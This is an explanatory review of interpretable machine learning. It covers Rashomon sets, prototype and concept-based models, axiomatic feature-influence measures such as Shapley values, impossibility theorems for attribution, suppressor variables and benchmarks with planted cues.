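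A large Rashomon set also lets users choose among models. Rudin and colleagues show a tool that displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for a dataset on reoffending. A user can look for a tree that meets a further requirement, such as a fairness constraint, without retraining.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a similar argument to Breiman in 2001. On the same data, his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception, but Rudin considers such results typical, and the evidence mostly supports her for noisy tabular data.

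### Prototype networks for images

Small trees and additive models are of little use when the features are raw pixels. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that deep networks far outperform traditional interpretable models on images. They instead keep the deep network and constrain only its last steps.

In a prototype network, a convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of vectors, f(x)ₐ, one for each position a. The network also stores a set of prototypes, vectors that represent parts of training images, such as a patch of a bird's wing. It compares each prototype pⱼ with every position and keeps the best match. The score for class c is a weighted sum of these matches:

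S_c(x) = Σⱼ w_cⱼ · maxₐ sim(pⱼ, f(x)ₐ)

A user can see which prototypes matched, where, and how much each added to the score. If a prototype shows the background instead of the bird, the user can object to it.

Donnelly and colleagues fixed everything except the weights w and calculated an approximate Rashomon set of good weightings. They did this for six convolutional networks on each of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs). Each calculation took less than 20 minutes. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, stopping early if no further removal would leave a good model. Test accuracy held steady in all 18 cases. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different.

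The experiment shows that one trained prototype network has many equally accurate variants. It does not measure how much accuracy is lost relative to an unconstrained network, although *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites several image methods that it says lose no accuracy. A person also cannot follow the whole calculation. The weighted sum is easy to read, but the convolutional network computes the similarity between patches, and two patches it scores as similar may look different to a person.

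Concept bottleneck models apply a similar constraint with words. They first predict concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Accuracy suffers if the list of concepts omits something useful, so some designs add a side channel that carries other information straight to the output. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) plots accuracy against interpretability for such designs, keeping only the settings that no other setting beats on both. This selection guarantees that accuracy falls as interpretability rises, so the plot is useful for showing how steeply it falls.

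### A language model with concepts built in

A language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are the words or word fragments it can produce. The largest test so far of a built-in constraint on such a model is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept module between the main network and the output layer, so that the score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

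To measure the module's effect on performance, they trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Their main model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of that difference in computing power, the comparison with and without the module better isolates the effect of interpretability than the 10 percent gap does.

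Here too, only the last step is constrained to be readable. A reader can see that a concept raised the score of a word, but the transformer that detected the concept is as opaque as any other. A small loss of accuracy from making the last step readable does not show that the whole model could be made readable with an equally small loss.

### Asking a finished model to explain itself

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and asks it to explain its answer. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues tested this in May 2026, in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, on four models that accept both images and text. Each model saw a few labelled pictures and then classified a new one, giving either the class alone or the class with one of four kinds of explanation: a short justification in plain language, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, or axioms in a formal logic.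 Mean accuracy fell from 93.8 percent with no explanation to 90.1 percent with axioms.

| Model | Class only | Plain language | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1% | 92.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

Most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the mean drops by only about 0.8 points, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better with axioms than without. These were small or inexpensive models, so the drop may be due more to their trouble with an unfamiliar format than to explanation in general.

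The loss in accuracy did not come with better explanations either. A separate language model graded, from 1 to 5, how fully the explanations mentioned what was in the image. Plain-language explanations averaged 3.62 and axioms averaged 2.31. A good grade would not show that an explanation is faithful, since a model can write a sensible justification that played no part in its decision. A prototype network, by contrast, computes the class score from the same match scores it shows the user.

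### Untested readers and conflicting explanations

Claims that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy often rest on an assumption about what people understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* judges interpretability by structural proxies such as the size of a tree, because no objective measure works across different kinds of model. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* is an exception because it measured the trade-off for five common algorithms in a study with people.

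Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, also tested interpretable models on users. They prepared 92 versions of an additive model that predicted demand for rental bicycles, all with similar accuracy but with different features, curves and interactions. Some of the 108 participants received versions adapted to their responses, and the rest did not. Adaptation led different people to different models, but it did not significantly improve the insights they drew. Both groups reported a strong understanding, but self-reports are weaker evidence of understanding than using a model well. The paper also cites two meta-studies that could not attribute improvements in people's task performance to explanations.

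Equally accurate models can also give conflicting accounts of the same data. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time in the FICO data and recorded how much each model's loss rose:

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
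| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

A bank that examined only the logistic regression would conclude that heavy use of credit is the main sign of default. The additive model is just as accurate but does not depend on that feature. Both descriptions can be correct because each applies to a different model. Part of the disagreement may come from features that carry overlapping information, which can make rankings of feature importance unstable.

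Having many good models therefore makes it easier to find an understandable classifier but harder to learn what causes defaults. Rudin accepts this and advises against inferring causes from any single model, however simple. Her group instead resamples the data many times, finds many good models for each sample, and reports the full range of each feature's importance across them.

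## Definitions of a feature's influence and what they cannot deliver

Scrambling a feature, as Rudin and colleagues did with the FICO data, is one way to measure its influence. Other definitions can rank the same model's features differently, even when every calculation is correct. Several researchers choose among definitions by starting from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable influence score should have, and proving that only one formula, or one family of formulas, satisfies them. The resulting scores can still mislead someone who needs to know something other than what the formula measures.

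### Counting changed labels in a dataset

An auditor may have a list of decisions but no access to the classifier that made them. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, proposed a measure for this case. The influence of feature i is

χᵢ = Σₐ Σ_b |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|

Here v(a) is the label, 0 or 1, that the classifier gave to input a, and (a₋ᵢ, b) is the same input with feature i changed to b. The sums cover only inputs in the dataset, so the measure counts pairs of these inputs that differ only in feature i and have different labels, and it counts each pair twice.

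The classifier f = x₁ OR x₂ outputs 0 only if both features are 0. In a dataset with all four possible inputs, changing x₁ changes the output only when x₂ is 0. This gives one pair of inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 0), so χ₁ = 2, and χ₂ = 2 for the same reason.

Datta and colleagues prove that χ is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that satisfies three axioms:

- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the label has influence 0.
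- **Symmetry:** renaming the features, or the values of a feature, does not change any influence.
- **Disjoint union:** if the inputs labelled 1 stay fixed, the influence for two separate batches of inputs labelled 0 is the sum of the influences for each batch, and likewise with the labels exchanged.

If renaming the features could change the scores, each feature could have its own constant factor, and scores would not be comparable across features. Without the disjoint union condition, other formulas, such as the square of χ, would also qualify.

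Game theorists often use a stronger axiom, additivity, which requires a feature's influence in the sum of two classifiers to equal the sum of its influences in each. Here, additivity would force every influence to be 0. Suppose the only feature takes the values 0 and 1. One classifier outputs 1 only for the value 0, and another outputs 1 only for the value 1. Swapping the names of the values turns one classifier into the other, so symmetry gives the feature the same influence k in both. Their outputs add up to 1 for every input, so the feature is a dummy in the sum and has influence 0. Additivity then requires k + k = 0, so k must be 0. Datta and colleagues extend this argument to any number of features.

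They tested their approach on Google's advertising system with 1,200 simulated users, who varied in gender, age group and language. For one advertisement in Spanish, language had an influence of 0.167, about five times its average across advertisements. The test worked because they could create every combination of features. Ordinary datasets rarely contain two people who differ in exactly one feature, and without such pairs χ is 0 whatever the classifier does.

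Even when pairs exist, the score can depend on a handful of them. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2025), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, analysed 20 COVID-19 patients. Three pairs differed only in diabetes and had different outcomes, so diabetes scored 6. They then treated age and dementia as dependent and kept only older patients with dementia and younger patients without it. One pair remained, and the score fell to 2. A chi-squared test of dependence between age and dementia gave a p-value of 0.025, so the choice between a threshold of 0.05 and one of 0.01 determines whether diabetes ranks second in influence or ties for last.

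### Replacing a feature with a random value

An auditor who can run the classifier can create the missing comparisons. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), define the influence of feature i as

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where Q is a quantity of interest, such as the share of women hired. X stands for the inputs as they are, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs after a random draw from feature i's overall distribution has replaced its value. The draw ignores the other features, which breaks any correlation with them.

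In one example, a moving company's classifier approves 20 percent of women. Replacing every woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves that share unchanged, but doing the same with weightlifting ability raises it. The classifier therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, although the two are correlated. This difference matters in some legal systems, where an employer may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

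Changing one feature at a time often reveals no influence. Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier to predict income from census data, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence. To see why, suppose an OR classifier takes two features, each an independent fair coin flip, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Replacing x₁ with a random value leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still 1. The same holds for x₂, so each feature has an influence of 0 on its own. Replacing both with random values gives an output of 1 with probability 3/4, so the two features together have an influence of 1/4.

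### Dividing up joint influence with the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the influence of changing all the features in a set S at once. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. As in SHAP, this is the average of what feature i adds over all orders. In the OR example, whichever feature changes first adds 0 and whichever changes last adds 1/4. Each feature comes last in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8.

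A Shapley value can also be negative. At the input (1, 0), the same calculation gives 3/8 to x₁ and −1/8 to x₂. The value for x₂ is negative because replacing its 0 with a random value could make an output of 1 more likely but never less likely.

Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties. Features that always add the same amount get equal scores (symmetry), and features that never add anything get 0 (dummy). The scores add up to v for all features together (efficiency), and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their scores (additivity). A game here is any assignment of a number v(S) to every set S. Dropping any one property lets in other rules:

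| Property dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Change the features in one fixed order. If x₁ goes first, it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1/4 |
| Dummy | Give every feature an equal share, even those the model ignores |
| Efficiency | Use the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight |
| Additivity | Give equal shares to all features that are not dummies |

Some of these alternatives are useful. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) lists several generalizations of the Shapley value, including ones that respect an order of precedence or a causal structure among the players. The Banzhaf value gives each feature 1/8 in the OR example, as the Shapley value does, but the two values differ for an OR of three coin flips. At (1, 1, 1), the joint influence is 1/8. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/24, which adds up to the full 1/8, while the Banzhaf value gives each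 1/32, which adds up to only 3/32.

Datta, Sen and Zick find additivity hard to justify for influence, since it implies that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by that constant. They prefer a later proof by H. P. Young, which replaces additivity and dummy with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires a feature's score to be at least as high in one game as in another if the feature adds at least as much to every set in the first game. But both proofs lead to the same unique formula, so anyone who accepts Young's axioms also gets additive scores.

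*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives the same kind of uniqueness for SHAP from slightly different properties, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses the standard properties for a causal version. All these theorems determine how to divide v once someone has chosen it, but not what v should be, and the choice of v can matter more than the division.

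### When one feature copies another

Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each half the time. The OR classifier then gives the same output as f = x₁, a classifier that ignores x₂, on every input that occurs. The same is true of the lesion and tag classifiers, whose outputs match each other on every input that occurs.

A Shapley value based on association defines a set's contribution by how far knowing its features changes the expected output. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so under both classifiers it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. A Shapley value based on intervention replaces features and runs the classifier on the result, even if the altered input never occurs. At (1, 1), the scores are:

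| Measure | OR classifier: x₁, x₂ | f = x₁: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Single intervention | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Shapley value by association | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Shapley value by intervention | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

Measures based on association therefore cannot distinguish the two classifiers, and the Shapley value by association assigns x₂ half the influence on a classifier that never uses it. The interventions distinguish them by running the classifiers on inputs such as (0, 1). Measures based on association can also miss a feature that the model uses, such as a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

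Datta, Sen and Zick found the same pattern in real data by training classifiers with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the output was 0.218 when gender was an input and 0.215 when it was not. For one classifier of arrest records, the correlation rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when they removed gender. Gender's influence, measured by intervention, was 0.036 for the census classifier and 0.149 for the arrest classifier when gender was an input, and exactly 0 for both when it was not.

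Intervention, unlike association, gives the right answer about whether a classifier uses gender. But intervention can create impossible inputs, on which the classifier's output may be arbitrary. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019) give the example of medical records in which changing one feature would create pregnant men.

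### Monotone influence measures

To avoid such inputs, Sliwinski and colleagues calculate influence from labelled data alone, without running the classifier, and do not require pairs that differ in a single feature. The scores for an input x form a vector:

φ(x) = Σ_y (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y)

The sum runs over all other inputs y in the data, and s is +1 if y has the same label as x and −1 otherwise. The weight α can be any non-negative function of the distance between x and y. The vector points towards inputs with the same label as x and away from the rest. A positive score for age means that, among similar people, higher age should make x's label more likely.

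Six axioms lead to this family. Shifting every data point by the same amount must not change the scores, and rotating the dataset must rotate the scores with it. Scores must change continuously with the data and stay the same if all labels swap. The fifth axiom, monotonicity, applies when, for example, old age is said to explain a rejected loan. Adding an older person whose loan was also rejected cannot lower the score for age, and adding an older person whose loan was approved cannot raise it. The last axiom, non-bias, requires every feature's expected score to be 0 if the other labels are random.

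The proof adds one data point at a time. Monotonicity and rotation together imply that adding a point y shifts the scores along the line from x to y. Moving and rotating the data then shows that the size of the shift can depend only on the distance between x and y and on whether their labels match. Non-bias makes matching and non-matching points count equally. Without it, matching points could carry more weight, and random labels would produce apparent influence whenever most of the data lay to one side of x.

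The axioms leave α open, and the choice of α can reverse the result. For the OR classifier with all four inputs in the data, each feature's score at (1, 1) is α(√2) − α(1). The point (0, 0) has a different label and raises both scores, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same label and each lower one score. If all points have equal weight, each score is 0. With α = 1/distance², which Sliwinski and colleagues used in their implementation, each score is −1/2. A negative score suggests that raising a feature makes an output of 1 less likely, which is never true of OR. Since the method uses only recorded labels, it also cannot distinguish the OR classifier from f = x₁ when x₂ is a copy of x₁.

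### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can mislead about nearby inputs

Users of influence scores often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. The theorem has four premises:

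1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
2. The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one that its own function would receive alone.
3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.
4. The model could be any of a rich class. Whatever behaviour the user wants to test near x, the class contains models with that behaviour and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

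SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two. For the other two, suppose a user decides from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature near x. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models in question whose output rises, and q the lowest over all those whose output falls. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1, and a coin flip gives p + q = 1.

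The proof relies on the distance between x and the baseline. If a model depends only on the feature in question, linearity and completeness fix that feature's score as the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Whatever the model's behaviour near x, changing the function outside that neighbourhood can give the score any value without altering that behaviour. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same score, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them.

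The example below has one feature, with x = 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. Each model joins its listed points with straight lines and continues in the same direction past 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | SHAP or integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

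Models A and B have the same score, but raising the feature raises one output and lowers the other. Models A and C have different scores but behave identically throughout the neighbourhood, so model C's score of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The plain gradient gives the right direction for all three models, although it would fail for larger changes.

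Model B's score of 1 correctly measures how much its output rises between 0 and 1, but the user asked what happens near 1.

The result is also a worst case, since p and q are minima over all the models in the class. A user could do better on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse averages for simple polynomials. One example is f = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1. The slope and the score then have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 percent of the time. If the baseline is fixed at 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree only about 2 percent of the time. The choice of baseline can therefore greatly change how often a score's sign differs from the slope's.

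Trained networks may also be better behaved than arbitrary functions. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see how the network's output responded, then tested whether influence scores could predict the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they do not show how well the methods identify larger regions.

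A user can avoid the theorem by making one of its premises false. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. If the whole baseline lies within the neighbourhood of interest, there is no gap between the two where the function could change unnoticed, but the scores then describe only small changes. Limiting how steep the model can be does not help, because the construction used in the proof still works with gentle slopes.

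Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and the output never changes by more than the feature does. If such a change exists, the output differs from its original value on at least a fifth of the range. Eleven random queries would detect it with a probability of about 91 percent, and they would never report a change if the output is constant over that range. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

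### Why collinear features have no stable ranking

Direct queries can settle what one model does, but retraining may produce a model that does something else. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three desirable properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model's scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
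- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if some pair of features has the "Rashomon property", which means that one model scores the first feature higher and another scores the second higher. This is because a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But one of the models scores the features in the opposite order, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

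Suppose, for example, that feature x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. The classifiers f = x₁ and f = x₂ are then equally accurate on data that occur. At (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are (1/2, 0) for f = x₁ and (0, 1/2) for f = x₂, so a fixed ranking that puts either feature first is wrong about one of the classifiers.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that a particular dataset has that property. The formal definition does not require the two models to be accurate, so the theorem matters in practice only if both orders occur within the Rashomon set, the models that a developer might plausibly train.

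Equally good models are likely to rank two features in opposite orders when the features are interchangeable. If swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. Correlation alone is not enough, because if x₂ is a noisier measurement of x₁, every good model may rely more on x₁. A training method also avoids opposite rankings if it always returns the same model or has a built-in preference for one feature.

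Changing the influence measure only partly resolves the conflict. Shapley values by association give exact copies equal scores, so neither classifier ranks one feature above the other. But if x₁ and x₂ match only 90 percent of the time, their scores at (1, 1) are 0.3 and 0.2 for f = x₁ and 0.2 and 0.3 for f = x₂, so the two classifiers again rank the features in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They predict the size of the instability less reliably. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, they assume a formula for how often the trees split on each feature and derive that the dominant feature in a correlated pair scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the ratio of splits in their own experiments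 was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean checked this derivation too, so the error comes from the assumptions.

Their remedy is to train many models with different random seeds and average each feature's importance. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, two rankings from single models disagreed on 18.7 percent of pairs within correlated groups. Averaging over 25 models reduced the disagreement to 3.7 percent. The number of models needed depends on the gap Δ between two features' average scores and on the standard deviation σ, across models, of the difference between their scores. Limiting reversals to 5 percent takes about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models, so halving the gap quadruples the number of models. For interchangeable features the gap is 0, so their averages should tie, and the ranking is then no longer complete.

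Averaging also changes what the scores describe. The average scores for the classifiers f = x₁ and f = x₂ are (1/4, 1/4), which correctly reflects that the data give no reason to prefer either feature. But each classifier uses only one feature. If a bank deploys f = x₁, an applicant it turns down needs the scores for that classifier, even if retraining would have produced the other one.

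## What counts as the right answer for an influence score

Checking an influence score requires ground truth, a right answer that does not come from the attribution method itself. Many researchers skip this check. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, and a third of those papers offered only anecdotal evidence for their methods.

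Researchers who do look for ground truth take it from the model's own formula, the process that generated the data, the measured effect of changing an input, or human annotation. These sources can disagree about a single decision. Take the classifier that detects disease from a hospital's tag, in data where every diseased patient's scan shows both a lesion and a tag:

| Source of ground truth | What should score highly in a diseased patient's scan |
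|---|---|
| The model's formula | The tag, because nothing else enters the formula |
| The data-generating process | The lesion and the tag, because both go with the disease |
| An intervention | The tag, because erasing it changes the output and erasing the lesion does not |
| A radiologist's annotation | The lesion |

### What each source can settle

A feature that does not appear in a formula has no influence on its output, so it should score 0. But the formula does not determine the size of the other scores. The right scores could be the coefficients or the amounts that the features add to the output, as in the example of the two investments.

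Researchers commonly use a linear model's coefficients as the right answer for every input. Rawal and colleagues object that this rewards a method for explaining every decision the same way. The usual measures of agreement also compare only the order or signs of the scores, so an explanation gets the same mark whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01.

Someone who generates artificial data knows which features determine the label, but a classifier trained on the data may have learned to use other features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model, and uses the second. It defines a feature as important if the feature influences the model's prediction, even if the model is relying on a spurious correlation.

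An intervention measures that influence directly, but the result depends on which change the researcher makes. In the earlier example of f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), removing one feature has no effect, but removing both does. A researcher who uses interventions as ground truth has to choose which features to change, by how much, and what to replace them with. Attribution methods involve the same choices, so a method can score well just because its choices match the test's.

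Human annotation tests plausibility, because annotators mark what they would use to decide and can't see what the model uses. For the tag classifier, a correct heatmap marks the tag and so fails a comparison with the radiologist's outline, which a wrong heatmap marking the lesion would pass. DFKI, a German AI research centre, also treats a comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility in its online catalogue of evaluation methods, and treats a comparison with ground truth from the data-generating process as a test of whether the explanation reflects the model.

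Annotators can also miss valid cues. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a model may use a real statistical pattern that experts do not yet know about, which could lead an expert to reject a correct explanation. So when a heatmap disagrees with radiologists, the radiologists, the attribution method or the classifier may be wrong.

### A feature that helps without predicting anything

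Ground truth about the data and ground truth about the model conflict most clearly over suppressor variables, which help a model cancel noise in another feature but carry no information about the label on their own. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Only the signal s determines the label, and d is an unrelated disturbance. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly.

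*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case with this structure. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the physiological marker that reveals it differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex (x₂) from the measured level (x₁).

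Suppose s is 1 for the half of patients who have the disease and −1 for the other half, and d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A classifier that uses only x₂ can be right no more than 50 percent of the time, on average. The best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 63 percent of the time, and the best one that uses both is always right.

For a patient with s = 1 and d = 3, the features are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1. The methods give these scores:

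| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value by association | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3, which makes x₂ look like strong evidence against the disease. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value by intervention give the same scores if the baseline is 0, because the model is linear. Even the Shapley value by association gives x₂ a positive score, because an observer who knows only that x₁ is 4 would put the probability of disease at 71 percent, and learning that x₂ is 3 would raise it to 100 percent.

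A suppressor can also have a larger weight than the feature it corrects. If x₂ recorded only half of d, the best model would be x₁ − 2x₂.

### Two verdicts on the suppressor

Haufe and colleagues count any nonzero score for x₂ as an error. They require a method to have the "statistical association property", meaning that it gives a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. In this example, x₁ is associated with the label and x₂ is not. By this standard, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient all fail.

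Their argument is based on how people use the scores. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may conclude that the disease is related to sex, and a scientist may look for a mechanism that does not exist. People can make the same mistake with simple models. The weights of x₁ − x₂ are easy to read, but the weight on x₂ does not show whether x₂ is related to the disease.

The opposing view is that the model does use x₂, so a faithful explanation has to report it. This follows from the definition Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt, and Wilming and colleagues themselves list both features as influencing the model's decision. If a clerk enters 0 for x₂ when the true value is 3, the output rises from 1 to 4. Replacing x₂ with 0 for all patients lowers accuracy from 100 to 63 percent.

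Intervening on d instead supports Haufe and colleagues. Changing d from 3 to 0 changes x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, and the output stays at 1. The output responds to x₂ only when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed, which is possible in a database but not in a patient.

Both verdicts are therefore correct, but they answer different questions. A hospital deciding which entries to double-check needs to know that an error in x₂ would ruin the diagnosis, while a researcher looking for risk factors needs to know that x₂ is not one. Neither answer is enough for an auditor checking for sex discrimination, because a nonzero score for sex could mean that the model treats men and women differently without good reason, or that it is removing a difference that would otherwise distort the result.

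One way to satisfy the association requirement is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output, as in the table's covariance row, where x₂ scores 0. Haufe and others proposed this method, called Pattern, for linear models in 2014. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to other models with PatternLocal, which first fits a simple linear model around the input, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among similar real examples. In their tests on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than the competing methods.

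A drawback of covariance is that it can give a high score to a feature the model ignores. If a third feature were a copy of s, its covariance with the output would be 1, even though f does not contain it. For the tag classifier, Pattern would score the lesion as highly as the tag, because both vary with the output in the same way.

### Planting an answer and checking that the model uses it

On ordinary data, nobody knows in advance which features a network uses, so researchers plant a cue and train a classifier that has to rely on it. According to DFKI, they can build images from simple shapes that determine the label, insert a trigger that changes the prediction, calculate labels from a few columns of random numbers, or assemble a mosaic in which only one tile belongs to the class.

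Such tests usually assume that an accurate model must be using the intended cue, which is safe only if nothing else predicts the label. Suppose a researcher labels photographs "A" or "B" at random, then stamps a small mark on every "A". The content of the photographs doesn't predict the label, so a classifier that ignored the mark would be right half the time. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time must be responding to the mark, or to its absence, in about nine images out of ten, since guessing on the remaining tenth would add only 5 points.

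As a further check, the researcher can intervene by removing the mark from an "A". If the output switches to "B", the mark made the difference. This check works even when other cues are present, a possibility that accuracy alone cannot rule out.

Misclassified images need separate treatment because the classifier may have used something other than the planted cue. An influence score that correctly identified what the classifier used would then be marked wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) excludes misclassified examples for this reason.

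The right answer is also unclear when the cue is missing. The absence of a mark identifies a "B", so a heatmap for a "B" might reasonably highlight where the mark would have been. This only works if the mark always appears in the same place.

### Early results with planted cues

Early benchmarks found both false alarms and missed shortcuts. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models for which the relative importance of features was known in advance. Each image in the dataset showed an object pasted onto a scene, with one label for the object and another for the scene. An object should matter more to a classifier trained to name objects than to one trained to name scenes. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

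In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered existing datasets so that the right attribution was known. They tested saliency maps, rationales (passages of text that a model selects as the basis for its decision) and attention weights, which some networks use to combine parts of an input. They found deficiencies in these methods and recommended that developers test new ones against known right answers before deploying them.

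Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for is a harder and more realistic task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested feature attribution, concept-based explanations, and rankings of training examples on models that were trained with planted shortcuts and verifiably relied on them. All three methods were ineffective when the user did not know the shortcut in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also suggested that models relied on a shortcut when they did not.

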